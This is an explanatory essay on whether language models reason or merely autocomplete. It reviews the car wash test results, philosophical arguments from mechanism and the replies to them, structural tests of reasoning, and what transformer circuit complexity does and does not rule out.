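# Whether language models reason or autocomplete: descriptions of mechanism and structural tests of reasoning

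## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by choosing one token after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People disagree about whether these systems reason. Some call them autocomplete, after the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word, and think this settles the question. Others reply that describing the mechanism leaves the question open, and that answering it requires looking at how a system's conclusions relate to its premises.

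In February 2026 a one-line question became the popular test case for this disagreement. Someone wants to wash a car and asks a chatbot: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a Mastodon user named Kevin tried the question on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four answered "walk". His post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

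### The car wash test

The best-known systematic version comes from Opper, a vendor that sells access to many companies' models through a single gateway. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich used that gateway to ask 53 models the question without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text). Each model had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk".

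Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five answered "drive" on all ten runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Thirty-three never answered "drive". The other fifteen gave both answers to the same prompt, including GPT-5, which was right seven times. Of the eleven models that had passed the single run, six failed at least once in the next ten, and one of those six failed every time.

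Many people had objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had the company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". In Wunderlich's tables, 46 of the 53 models did worse than that, though his text gives the number as 48. The comparison is rough. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times in ten, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence, so the data cannot show that it matches the average person. Rapidata places its tasks in consumer apps, where people can choose to answer a question instead of watching an advertisement, so the human figure probably describes quick answers from people with nothing at stake. Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, since the article recommends the company's tools for supplying models with context, but it published the answers from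 every run, so anyone can check the counts.

These scores are for models from early 2026. In a later, undated poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose "walk" and 12 chose "drive". Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, therefore seems to go too far in saying that the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned it. Models also fail other questions of this kind. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions that combine an impossible premise with numbers that prompt a calculation, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of the twelve models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the impossibility and declined to go along with it in 54.8 percent of cases. They selected questions that tend to make models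 fail, so this figure doesn't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

### Two positions from a forum

An exchange on a discussion forum that February illustrates the two positions. One user had given a model sixteen general rules about quantities in bounded systems, then asked about cases the rules did not mention, including a 4-ounce cup that already held 3 ounces. The user presented the model's correct answers as a sign of deduction. zalgotext (2026) disagreed, calling language models "statistical auto-complete tools". zalgotext argued that the model had needed the rules, that it would probably get some answers wrong if asked a hundred times, and that models like it fell for trivial trick questions. zalgotext took these points as support for the claim that such systems "simply generate output based on their input and internal statistical calculations".

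The first user replied that every reasoner needs premises and that people also make mistakes under load. The user argued that calling a model complicated math and clever programming describes its implementation but leaves its function open, adding that neurons are electrochemical signals and nobody concludes from this that people don't reason. In a later comment, the same user said that the question is decided by whether the system's behavior has the structure of reasoning.

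The post by zalgotext mixes two kinds of argument. The remark about internal statistical calculations is an argument from mechanism, which infers from a description of how a system works that it does not reason. The complaints about trick questions and repeated runs are about behavior, and someone who rejects the argument from mechanism can still count them against the model. The exchange has no value as evidence because it consists of two pseudonymous people arguing over one informal demonstration.

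The day after the exchange, the user who had defended the models posted a run of the car wash question on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. It answered "drive", citing travel time, weather, parking and effort, and added that an exceptionally pleasant, sheltered walk might make walking the better choice. It never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Wunderlich had found the same omission in two of Perplexity's models, which answered "drive" on the single run on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. On the ten reruns, one of them, Sonar, made the same argument about food production every time but concluded "walk".

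Answering "drive" when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash to wash the car is weak evidence of reasoning. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two imaginary models that both give this answer. One takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, while the other has learned to default to "drive" on walk-or-drive questions. If the errand is changed to buying a gift card at the car wash, only the first model switches to "walk". Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as replacing a heavy couch with a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the better choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied. When the requirement was removed, it still chose as if the requirement applied in 18 percent of trials, compared with about 10 percent for human raters.

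Conversely, sometimes the reason includes the relevant fact, but the answer doesn't follow from it. Opper's published raw answers include ten from Claude Opus 4.1, all of them "walk". Several of the reasons include the fact that the car will have to go to the wash anyway, but add an invented preliminary trip on foot to pay or look around. Wu and colleagues counted cases like this and found that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the trap but complied anyway on 44.0 percent of all the questions, and avoided it on only 27.1 percent.

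### How a language model produces text

The program first splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. A neural network then passes these lists through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds them using weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training has set. At the end the network gives a score *z* to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

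p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The result is the next-token distribution. The program samples (draws) one token from it, appends that token to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens.

Li and colleagues gave the car wash question to seven models with public weights, setting the distance at 100 meters, and measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at the point where the answer was due. They report the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Six of the seven models favored "walk", with average scores between +2.2 and +13.8. A score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive". If those were the only possible words, a program sampling at temperature 1 would answer "walk" about nine times in ten and "drive" about once in ten. Halving the temperature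 squares the ratio, to about 81 to 1, and near zero the program always picks the likelier word. Sampling is how one model can give both answers to the same prompt, as fifteen of the models Wunderlich tested did.

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large amount of text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. It is about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average penalty. The penalty depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, not on how it computes them.

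After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics, the score can record whether the final result is correct. Wu and colleagues credit recent gains to several techniques, including group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After this stage, the model's probabilities reflect which answers earned reward as well as what a human author would have written next.

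The text that a language model writes before it answers is called a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning has made it more important. Researchers first obtained it by asking for it in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. The network does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a longer chain allows more computation, and each token becomes input for the tokens after it.

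Chris Hay, another scientist IBM interviewed, said that the models failing the car wash question were typically small ones or ones with this "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right eight times in ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right two times in ten, and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

### Levels of description

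Much of the dispute concerns which description of a system bears on whether it reasons. In a 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe anything that processes information. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. A pocket calculator, for example, takes two numbers and returns their sum because someone needs a total. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and how the device represents the numbers, for instance as binary digits that it adds column by column, carrying where needed. The implementational level describes the physical medium, which in a calculator is transistors switching between voltages.

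The levels constrain one another loosely. A mechanical adding machine and an electronic calculator compute the same sums in different media, and two electronic calculators can agree on every sum while using different procedures. Saying that a calculator is only voltages in silicon correctly describes its medium but leaves open whether it adds. People dispute whether the same holds for language models and reasoning, since reasoning, unlike addition, may require a particular kind of procedure.

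### What "autocomplete" can mean

*Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes the confusion that arises because people often mean different things when they say a model is "just" matching patterns or stitching phrases together. "Autocomplete" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the training objective, the way the model outputs text, or the procedure inside the network.

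"Autocomplete" fits the pretraining objective exactly but fits later reinforcement learning badly. It also fits how every model described so far produces text, because each one emits a token, adds it to the input and emits another. A person dictating a proof also produces one word at a time, so this description of the output leaves open what happens in the network before each token appears.

Calling a language model "autocomplete" is a much stronger claim when the word describes the procedure inside the model. A simple phone keyboard can use a table of counts to find and suggest the words that have most often followed the last two. A language model that is autocomplete in this sense also works from surface associations between words, only with far more of them. On the car wash question, such a procedure would only link a short distance with "walk".

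Li and colleagues tested something close to this by varying the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where the car does not matter. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance along nearly the same curve for both trips, but it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car therefore counted as one consideration weighed against the short distance. It made driving more likely, but did not settle the question, since the preference for driving to the car wash did not hold at every distance.

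The one model that favored "drive" at 100 meters, GPT-OSS-120B, fits the same pattern. It had only a weak preference for walking when the coffee was 10 meters away, and the usual shift was enough to reverse that preference. In Wunderlich's test, with a different wording and half the distance, the same model answered "drive" once in ten runs. Li and colleagues draw conclusions only about the models' behavior, not their internal computation.

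Their experiment applies a structural criterion, which judges reasoning by how conclusions relate to premises and to each other, whatever the system is made of. Three such criteria recur in the research. Consistency under reversal means giving compatible answers when a relation, comparison or inference is reversed. For example, a system that ranks the car wash as nearer than the pharmacy also ranks the pharmacy as farther away than the car wash. Premise-dependence, which the gift card question tests, means that the conclusion changes when a relevant premise changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. Valid inference means taking steps whose conclusions must be true if their premises are true.

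## The argument from mechanism and its replies

The argument from mechanism has three steps:

1. A language model predicts tokens.
2. Predicting tokens is not reasoning.
3. Therefore, a language model does not reason.

Few people dispute step 1 as a description of how a model produces text. The argument depends on step 2, which can mean two things. On a weak reading, predicting tokens and reasoning are different activities. That is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can predict tokens by reasoning. Someone who fills in the blank in "17 × 24 = __" is predicting a piece of text, and may multiply to do so. On a strong reading, nothing that works by predicting tokens can reason. The conclusion follows from this claim, but the claim is sweeping and needs its own support.

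The argument from mechanism could be supported in several ways. Reasoning may require understanding what words mean, and a system might be able to predict words without that understanding. The procedure a model uses to predict may be too shallow to count as reasoning. Or prediction may explain everything a model does, leaving nothing for reasoning to explain. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the argument, which treats language models as Markov kernels and argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit them.

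### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a program could produce all the right answers and understand nothing. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook written in English. Chinese speakers outside pass in written questions. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the reply it gives and passes it back, and the people outside find the answers sensible. The person follows the rulebook just as a computer runs a program, yet still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program works only on the form of symbols, and form alone does not supply meaning.

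This argument applies to every program, including one that proves theorems by explicit rules, so it does not depend on token prediction. Its conclusion is about understanding, so it applies to reasoning only if reasoning requires understanding. Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and denied only that a program could be enough for thinking.

According to the systems reply, which Searle discussed in the same paper, the person is one part of a larger system, and the room as a whole may understand Chinese. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro supports this reply by pointing out that no single neuron understands anything. If a part's lack of understanding carried over to the whole, people would not understand language either.

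Searle answered the systems reply by having the person memorize the rulebook and leave the room. The person now contains the whole system and, Searle maintained, still understands no Chinese. Gilestro's point about neurons does not answer this version, because Searle is no longer drawing a conclusion about the whole from a fact about one part. A defender of the systems reply has to say that the memorized rules form a second system in the person's head, which understands Chinese while the person doesn't. That sounds odd, but nobody could memorize a rulebook that large, so intuitions about the case are weak evidence either way.

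### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They described a model as stitching together pieces of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper dealt with other matters, including the environmental cost of training, the biases that models absorb from internet text, and the risk that fluent text leads readers to see understanding that isn't there. Gilestro considers the phrase a reasonable description of models from that time, such as GPT-2, but objects to people still applying it to current ones.

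In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) distinguish calling a model a parrot from calling it a mere predictor. A mechanism that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to their meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words. The three philosophers expect the dispute over meaning to depend largely on distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning lies in how it is used alongside other words. Anyone who uses the parrot image to show that models can't reason therefore needs two further premises, that models have no access to meaning and that reasoning requires such access.

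### Shanahan on "believes" and "reasons"

People often cite Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, in support of the argument from mechanism. In an article on how to talk about language models, he argued that a bare model has no real knowledge because all it does "at a fundamental level" is predict sequences. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quoted other sentences from the article as an explicit statement of the view that models are just next-token predictors.

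Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected that reading. He explained that when he denies that models literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model outputs, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He also regretted writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as".

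Shanahan's caution about the word "belief" varies with the system. A bare model is a function from text to probabilities, and does nothing until another program runs it. A simple chatbot can answer users, but it can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks "belief" applies most naturally to a creature that finds something out about the world and changes what it says and does as a result. Systems that take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot come closer to this, so the word needs fewer caveats for them. These systems now include the main commercial chatbots, which search the web and run code.

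Shanahan's original article left open whether language models reason. He considered this a harder question than whether they have beliefs, because logic doesn't depend on content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. So a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to calling what it does reasoning.

Shanahan worried about whether a language model's reasoning can be trusted. A theorem prover, a program that derives consequences by fixed logical rules, can be trusted because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of the proof. A language model may only imitate the well-formed arguments in its training text. He recommended caution about the word "reasoning" until someone finds a mechanism inside a model that works as faithfully as a theorem prover's, a demand that evidence about the model's procedure could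 meet. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he wrote with Beth Singler, describes current models as "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'".

The squirgle example also weakens the argument that a system with no grasp of meaning cannot reason. If validity depends on form alone, such a system could still draw valid inferences, and the arguments of Searle and Bender would not show otherwise. Their arguments have more force against everyday reasoning. A reasoner cannot tell from the form of the car wash question that the car has to be there, and has to know what washing a car involves.

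### From "X" to "just X"

Many critics skip these supporting arguments and conclude that a model can't reason directly from a description of its mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. It consists of arguing that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. By the same reasoning, a piano can't produce harmony because it is merely hammers striking strings.

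Millière and Buckner also explain that repairing the argument would require evidence that a system of this kind inherently can't have the capacity in question. They think that facts about a model's architecture, size and training objective often can't provide this evidence, so researchers have to study how trained models behave and what happens inside them.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) find the same gap in the inference that a language model is "just" autocomplete. The sceptics they criticize show that the model does something that can be called autocompletion, but don't justify adding "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

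The two philosophers also consider a version of the argument with the added premise that prediction fully explains everything the system does. They object that nobody knows how to establish this premise, for language models or for brains. They also argue that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has granted that models do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

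The dilemma seems too quick, because a sceptic can argue without assuming the conclusion. The sceptic can start from facts that both sides accept, such as which text a model produces for which prompt, and argue that if prediction explains all of them, there is no reason to add reasoning to the account. This argument works only if prediction does explain them, and Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give a reason to doubt that prediction alone does. They compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction can't explain why only one of them is good at naming pitchers from the 1970s. The sceptic can add the training text to the explanation, but that raises the question of what the model learned from it.

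Even a complete explanation of a language model's output in terms of prediction would not rule out reasoning, just as a complete description of a calculator's voltages does not rule out addition.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call confident dismissals of this type "Justaism", citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Their online collection of examples includes "statistical auto-complete", a phrase zalgotext also used on the forum. They complain that people who say "it's just a next-token predictor" or "it's just a machine" often don't specify which capacity the machine lacks. They accept that defining cognition as exclusively human would be a logically valid reply, but find it too restrictive, since research on animals advanced when scientists attributed to them capacities once reserved for people.

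Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt Searle from their criticism, along with a 2020 paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of text alone. These critics name a capacity they believe is missing and explain why. The rebuttal therefore works against the slogan but does not answer the best arguments for it. Hussain and colleagues also acknowledge that they make no positive case that language models have cognition.

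### What shaped a system and how it works

Other replies concern training. Critics infer that because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it can be doing inside. But a simple objective can produce a complicated system. Hussain and colleagues make this point with a deliberately silly parallel. Evolution selects for reproduction, so by the critics' logic people are "just next-child producers".

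Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, draws a parallel with evolution, which shaped the brain that a person uses to solve a math problem, though the person isn't thinking about reproduction while solving it. He adds a closer comparison with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting when it is wrong. If learning by prediction ruled out reasoning, this theory would imply that people don't reason.

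He also describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. The model represents quantities, such as the number of characters so far in the line, along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody could have inferred this procedure from the training objective.

However, the line-break research doesn't establish Alexander's further claim that the processes prediction has created in people and in AI systems both look like "good, normal thinking". It reveals an unexpected method of counting characters, which a system could have whether or not it reasons about anything else. Likewise, evolution shows that a simple objective can produce a reasoner, but not that training on text has done so.

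Grzankowski, Downes and Forber have a different reply, based on later training. A critic who calls a model just a token predictor could have chosen a lower-level description and called it just a number cruncher. The reason to describe it as a token predictor instead is that developers optimized its numbers for predicting tokens. But developers then optimized the model for answering questions and giving advice, so the same reason supports a higher-level description.

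They draw a comparison with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started refining it for play. They think WD-40 is still a water displacer, despite its use as a lubricant, because they found little evidence that the company ever improved it for that purpose. This argument establishes what a model is for, but not that it reasons, since a system optimized to answer reasoning questions might answer them by some other means.

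Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, uses Marr's levels of analysis to argue that "pattern matching" describes the task a model performs, at the computational level, and gives almost no information about the algorithm. Kelly compares the phrase to describing a river as just gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river carves one landscape and not another.

Kelly nevertheless denies that models are in the position of a reasoner. On Kelly's account, training compresses text, keeping recurring statistical structure but losing the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. A model can then write what reads as an appeal to evidence without relying on any. This account is plausible for facts that a model recalls from training, but less clearly so for questions that supply their own premises, because the evidence is in the prompt and a tester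 can check whether the answer depends on it.

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) also reject Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument, based on considerations about rationality, that language models do not think. But they concede much to the sceptics by suggesting that if models think at all, they probably do so only by association. In associative thinking, one thought brings up another because the two are linked, whether or not the first is a reason for the second. A system limited to this could think without reasoning, and would be close to what people mean when they call the procedure inside a model "autocomplete".

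### Parity with the brain

Gilestro gives a stricter version of the comparison with neurons that the forum user made to defend language models. If the fact that language models predict tokens justifies concluding that they do not really reason, then the fact that brains propagate action potentials (the electrical pulses that neurons send) justifies the same conclusion about brains. That conclusion is absurd, so the inference is invalid.

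This reply works against anyone who argues from the physical medium alone. It works less well against the usual argument from mechanism, because electrical pulses and token prediction belong to different levels of description. Electrical pulses are the brain's medium, and their counterpart in a language model is the switching of transistors. Gilestro treats token prediction as a description of the lowest implementation layer. Kelly places it at the computational level, which fits Marr's definitions better because token prediction specifies what the system computes. A fair comparison has to use descriptions from the same row of the following table.

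| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped it | Evolution, then learning, perhaps largely by predicting sensory input | Developers' choices, then training to predict tokens and earn reward |
| What it computes | Disputed | Probabilities for the next token |
| By what procedure | Known only in part | Known only in part |
| In what medium | Neurons | Transistors |

Comparing neurons with transistors shows only that the physical medium doesn't settle whether a system reasons. Alexander compares two processes at the same level of description, predicting sensory input and predicting tokens. This comparison is more relevant, but it depends on predictive coding being roughly right about the brain, and he calls the analogy very close but not exact.

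The procedure matters most to a critic who thinks that models work by shallow association. Gilestro also makes a claim about procedure, writing that brains too implement cognition through "statistical pattern-completion over neural activations". A critic doesn't have to accept this claim. Philosophers in the tradition of Jerry Fodor hold that people think by applying rules to structured mental symbols, and on their view this is the important difference between brains and pattern-completing machines.

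The comparison with brains can refute the inference from mechanism, but it can't show that language models reason. People reject the inference's conclusion about brains because they already know that people reason, and nobody has the same independent knowledge about language models.

### Good performance, bad performance

Gilestro writes mainly about how people respond when something they have judged incapable performs well. In what he calls the mimicry trap, a person is already committed to the view that a certain kind of entity lacks a capacity. When the entity does something that would count as evidence of that capacity in anyone else, the person reclassifies the evidence as imitation or surface patterning and keeps the original view.

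One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her before certifying that she had written her own poems, but Thomas Jefferson still denied years later that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the error. Another example is an experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator and learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar. When tested alone, they rolled the closest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved, which suggests that they had learned more than how to copy a movement.

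Gilestro proposes checking whether a sceptic is in the trap by asking what result would change the sceptic's mind. A good answer describes a test that someone could run, that would also count as evidence for a person or an animal, and that is fixed before the results come in. The structural criteria can meet all three conditions. Li and colleagues, for example, gave their paired car wash questions to human raters as well as to models. Sceptics who point to failures on such questions avoid the trap if they would revise their view when models passed. A sceptic who relies on the argument from mechanism alone is still in it, because a model that passed every test would still predict tokens.

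Those who demand a test for reasoning have to allow evidence about how a system works internally. Someone who thinks reasoning requires a certain procedure can consistently deny that good answers alone would prove it, because a machine could give the same answers by looking them up in a stored list. Gilestro accepts this and proposes that evidence about mechanism should set the initial probability that a system is intelligent, which its behavior then raises or lowers. But he defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across many environments. A system could have that capacity without reasoning, so evidence for intelligence in his sense is not necessarily evidence for reasoning.

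Conversely, bad performance may not show that a model lacks an ability. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a speaker does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf applied this distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Millière and Rathkopf's view that a model may perform below its competence because the task makes additional demands, because the model runs out of computation, or because one internal mechanism interferes with another.

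Language models are known for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare its failure to a problem of perception. They also discuss the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Early or smaller models often did the same. The car wash question is similar, since a familiar kind of question prompts a familiar answer. People who fall for the Moses illusion can still reason, so a single failure of this sort doesn't show that a model can't reason.

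This defense can become as immune to evidence as the mimicry trap, because if a defender attributes every failure to performance, no result could count against the model's competence. The explanation therefore has to be testable. For "strawberry", a tester can put spaces between the letters and see whether the model now counts correctly. For the car wash, no comparable obstacle is obvious, since the model receives every word it needs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that failures to generalize can lower confidence that a model has a capacity, and object only to treating them as decisive.

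### Reasoning models as a different case

Most of these arguments treat all language models alike. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that the label "stochastic parrot" suited early language models but no longer fits reasoning models. They point to the added training on worked solutions and on rewards from human raters or checking programs. They also note that a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to try an approach, find an error and start again, so it gains information from its own output, which a parrot does not.

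Kempt and Lavie call this "simulated reasoning" and count it as part of the range of human reasoning. They think it is brittle because it lacks common sense and grounding in the world. They discuss an objection from Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that people reason from causal theories about the world, while language models only compute outputs from data. As Kempt and Lavie present it, the objection implies that models cannot strictly deduce anything. That seems to go too far, since concluding that Gilfred is splonky requires no theory of how the world works. Causal knowledge matters more for problems like the car wash, where the decisive premise is unstated.

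The distinction between older models and reasoning models is less sharp than Kempt and Lavie suggest. Developers already used human ratings to train the original ChatGPT, and chains of thought are older than reasoning models. Reasoning models still produce text by predicting one token after another. If token prediction ruled out reasoning, these models could not reason either, so anyone who accepts Kempt and Lavie's account must give up the strong reading of step 2.

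Their case depends instead on the claim that a reasoning model uses its written steps to reach its answer. But a model could in effect settle on an answer first and then write plausible steps, and its chain of thought would then be a poor guide to whether it had reasoned.

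## What the mathematics of next-token prediction rules out

Bertram Højer, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, gives the most exact version of the argument from mechanism in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. He reviews definitions of reasoning and finds that most describe thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. He argues that these definitions don't fit how language models learn or produce text.

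### Language models as Markov kernels

A Markov process is one whose next state depends only on its current state. A language model has a finite vocabulary and can read only a limited number of tokens at once. If the state is the text the model can currently read, generating text is a Markov process, because the state fixes the probabilities for the next token, and adding that token produces the next state. The function that assigns these probabilities given the state is a Markov kernel, which Højer writes as κ(· | *x*), where *x* is the context.

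Pretraining adjusts the weights until the kernel's probabilities come close to those in the training text. Højer points out that this objective doesn't require a model to follow any logical rule, such as treating two equivalent prompts alike or concluding B from A and "if A, then B". He argues that when a model does follow such a rule, it is reproducing a regularity in its training data. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample.

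He also proposes two measures of how closely a kernel follows logic. The first, transformation invariance, means that the output distribution stays nearly the same when someone rewrites the input without changing its logic, for instance by reordering the premises. For every such rewriting *t*, the model has to satisfy

V(κ(· | *x*), κ(· | *t*(*x*))) ≤ ε

where V is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each outcome. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, but an equivalent prompt changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2. The model passes if the tester tolerates an ε of 0.25 and fails if the tester tolerates only 0.05. "Yes" is the likelier answer both times, so a program that always picked the likeliest token would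 hide the difference.

The second measure, inferential invariance, concerns a particular rule of logic. Whenever a conclusion *y* follows from *x* by that rule, the model has to satisfy

κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

and has to keep doing so when the input is reworded. If "yes" is the valid conclusion in the example and δ is 0.1, the model passes on the original prompt and fails on the rewritten one.

Transformation invariance is weak evidence by itself, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would have it perfectly. Testing inferential invariance requires a question with one right answer, because if the same premises support both B and C, the two can't each have a probability of 0.9. The kernel also covers only the next token, and a model may begin its answers to two equivalent prompts with different words before reaching the same conclusion, so it makes more sense to compare final answers.

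### What the Markov description leaves open

The Markov description fits too many systems to exclude reasoning. A theorem prover running on a computer with finite memory is also a finite-state Markov process. Its state is the contents of the memory, and its program gives the next state a probability of 1. It still applies the rules of logic exactly. The mathematical term for Markov processes, "memoryless", can also mislead, because a language model's state includes the prompt and the text it has written so far, up to the limit of its context.

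The description also doesn't specify how a system computes its kernel. A simple phone keyboard can store its kernel as a table. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, a complete table would need 10^500,000 rows, so the model has to use a more compact procedure. Højer accepts that the kernel is only implicit in the weights, and leaves open whether the network's added complexity should change how people describe it. Concluding from the kernel alone that a model can't reason would be the redescription fallacy.

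His point about the training objective is stronger. Unlike a theorem prover's built-in rules, pretraining doesn't guarantee valid steps. But a model may still learn to follow a rule without that guarantee. In a text full of correct arithmetic, a procedure that does the arithmetic predicts the next token better than one that doesn't.

People have no guarantee of validity either. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on invariance as a principle of rational choice. They showed that people violate it, for example by choosing differently between the same two medical programs when the outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. If any ε above zero ruled out reasoning, it would rule out human reasoning too.

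Højer's measures are structural criteria, so they could test whether models reason. Højer denies this, writing that good scores would only illustrate the stability of the kernel. On that view, no score could be evidence that a model reasons, a position Gilestro calls the mimicry trap. Højer's planned experiments are more open to evidence. He intends to train small transformers on artificial data whose logical structure he controls and see how the two measures respond.

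### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Facts about mechanism do settle some narrower questions, including which problems a model can solve without writing anything down. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which each layer updates every position in the text at once, using information from earlier positions. One pass through the network therefore takes a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the prompt is.

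Some problems seem to need more stages as they get longer. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after following a list of instructions for rearranging them. The obvious way is to carry out the instructions one at a time, but a long enough list will contain more instructions than the network has layers.

Theorists state the limits in terms of circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with the best possible weights.

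That appears to exclude much ordinary deduction. The problems that Merrill and Sabharwal place out of reach include Horn-clause satisfiability, which amounts to working out what follows from facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". They also include deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, and simulating every finite-state machine, a device that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The cup problem requires simulating such a machine.

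These exclusions depend on unproved conjectures that some problems a computer can solve quickly step by step can't be solved in a fixed number of parallel stages. Most theorists believe this, but if it were false, the exclusions might not hold.

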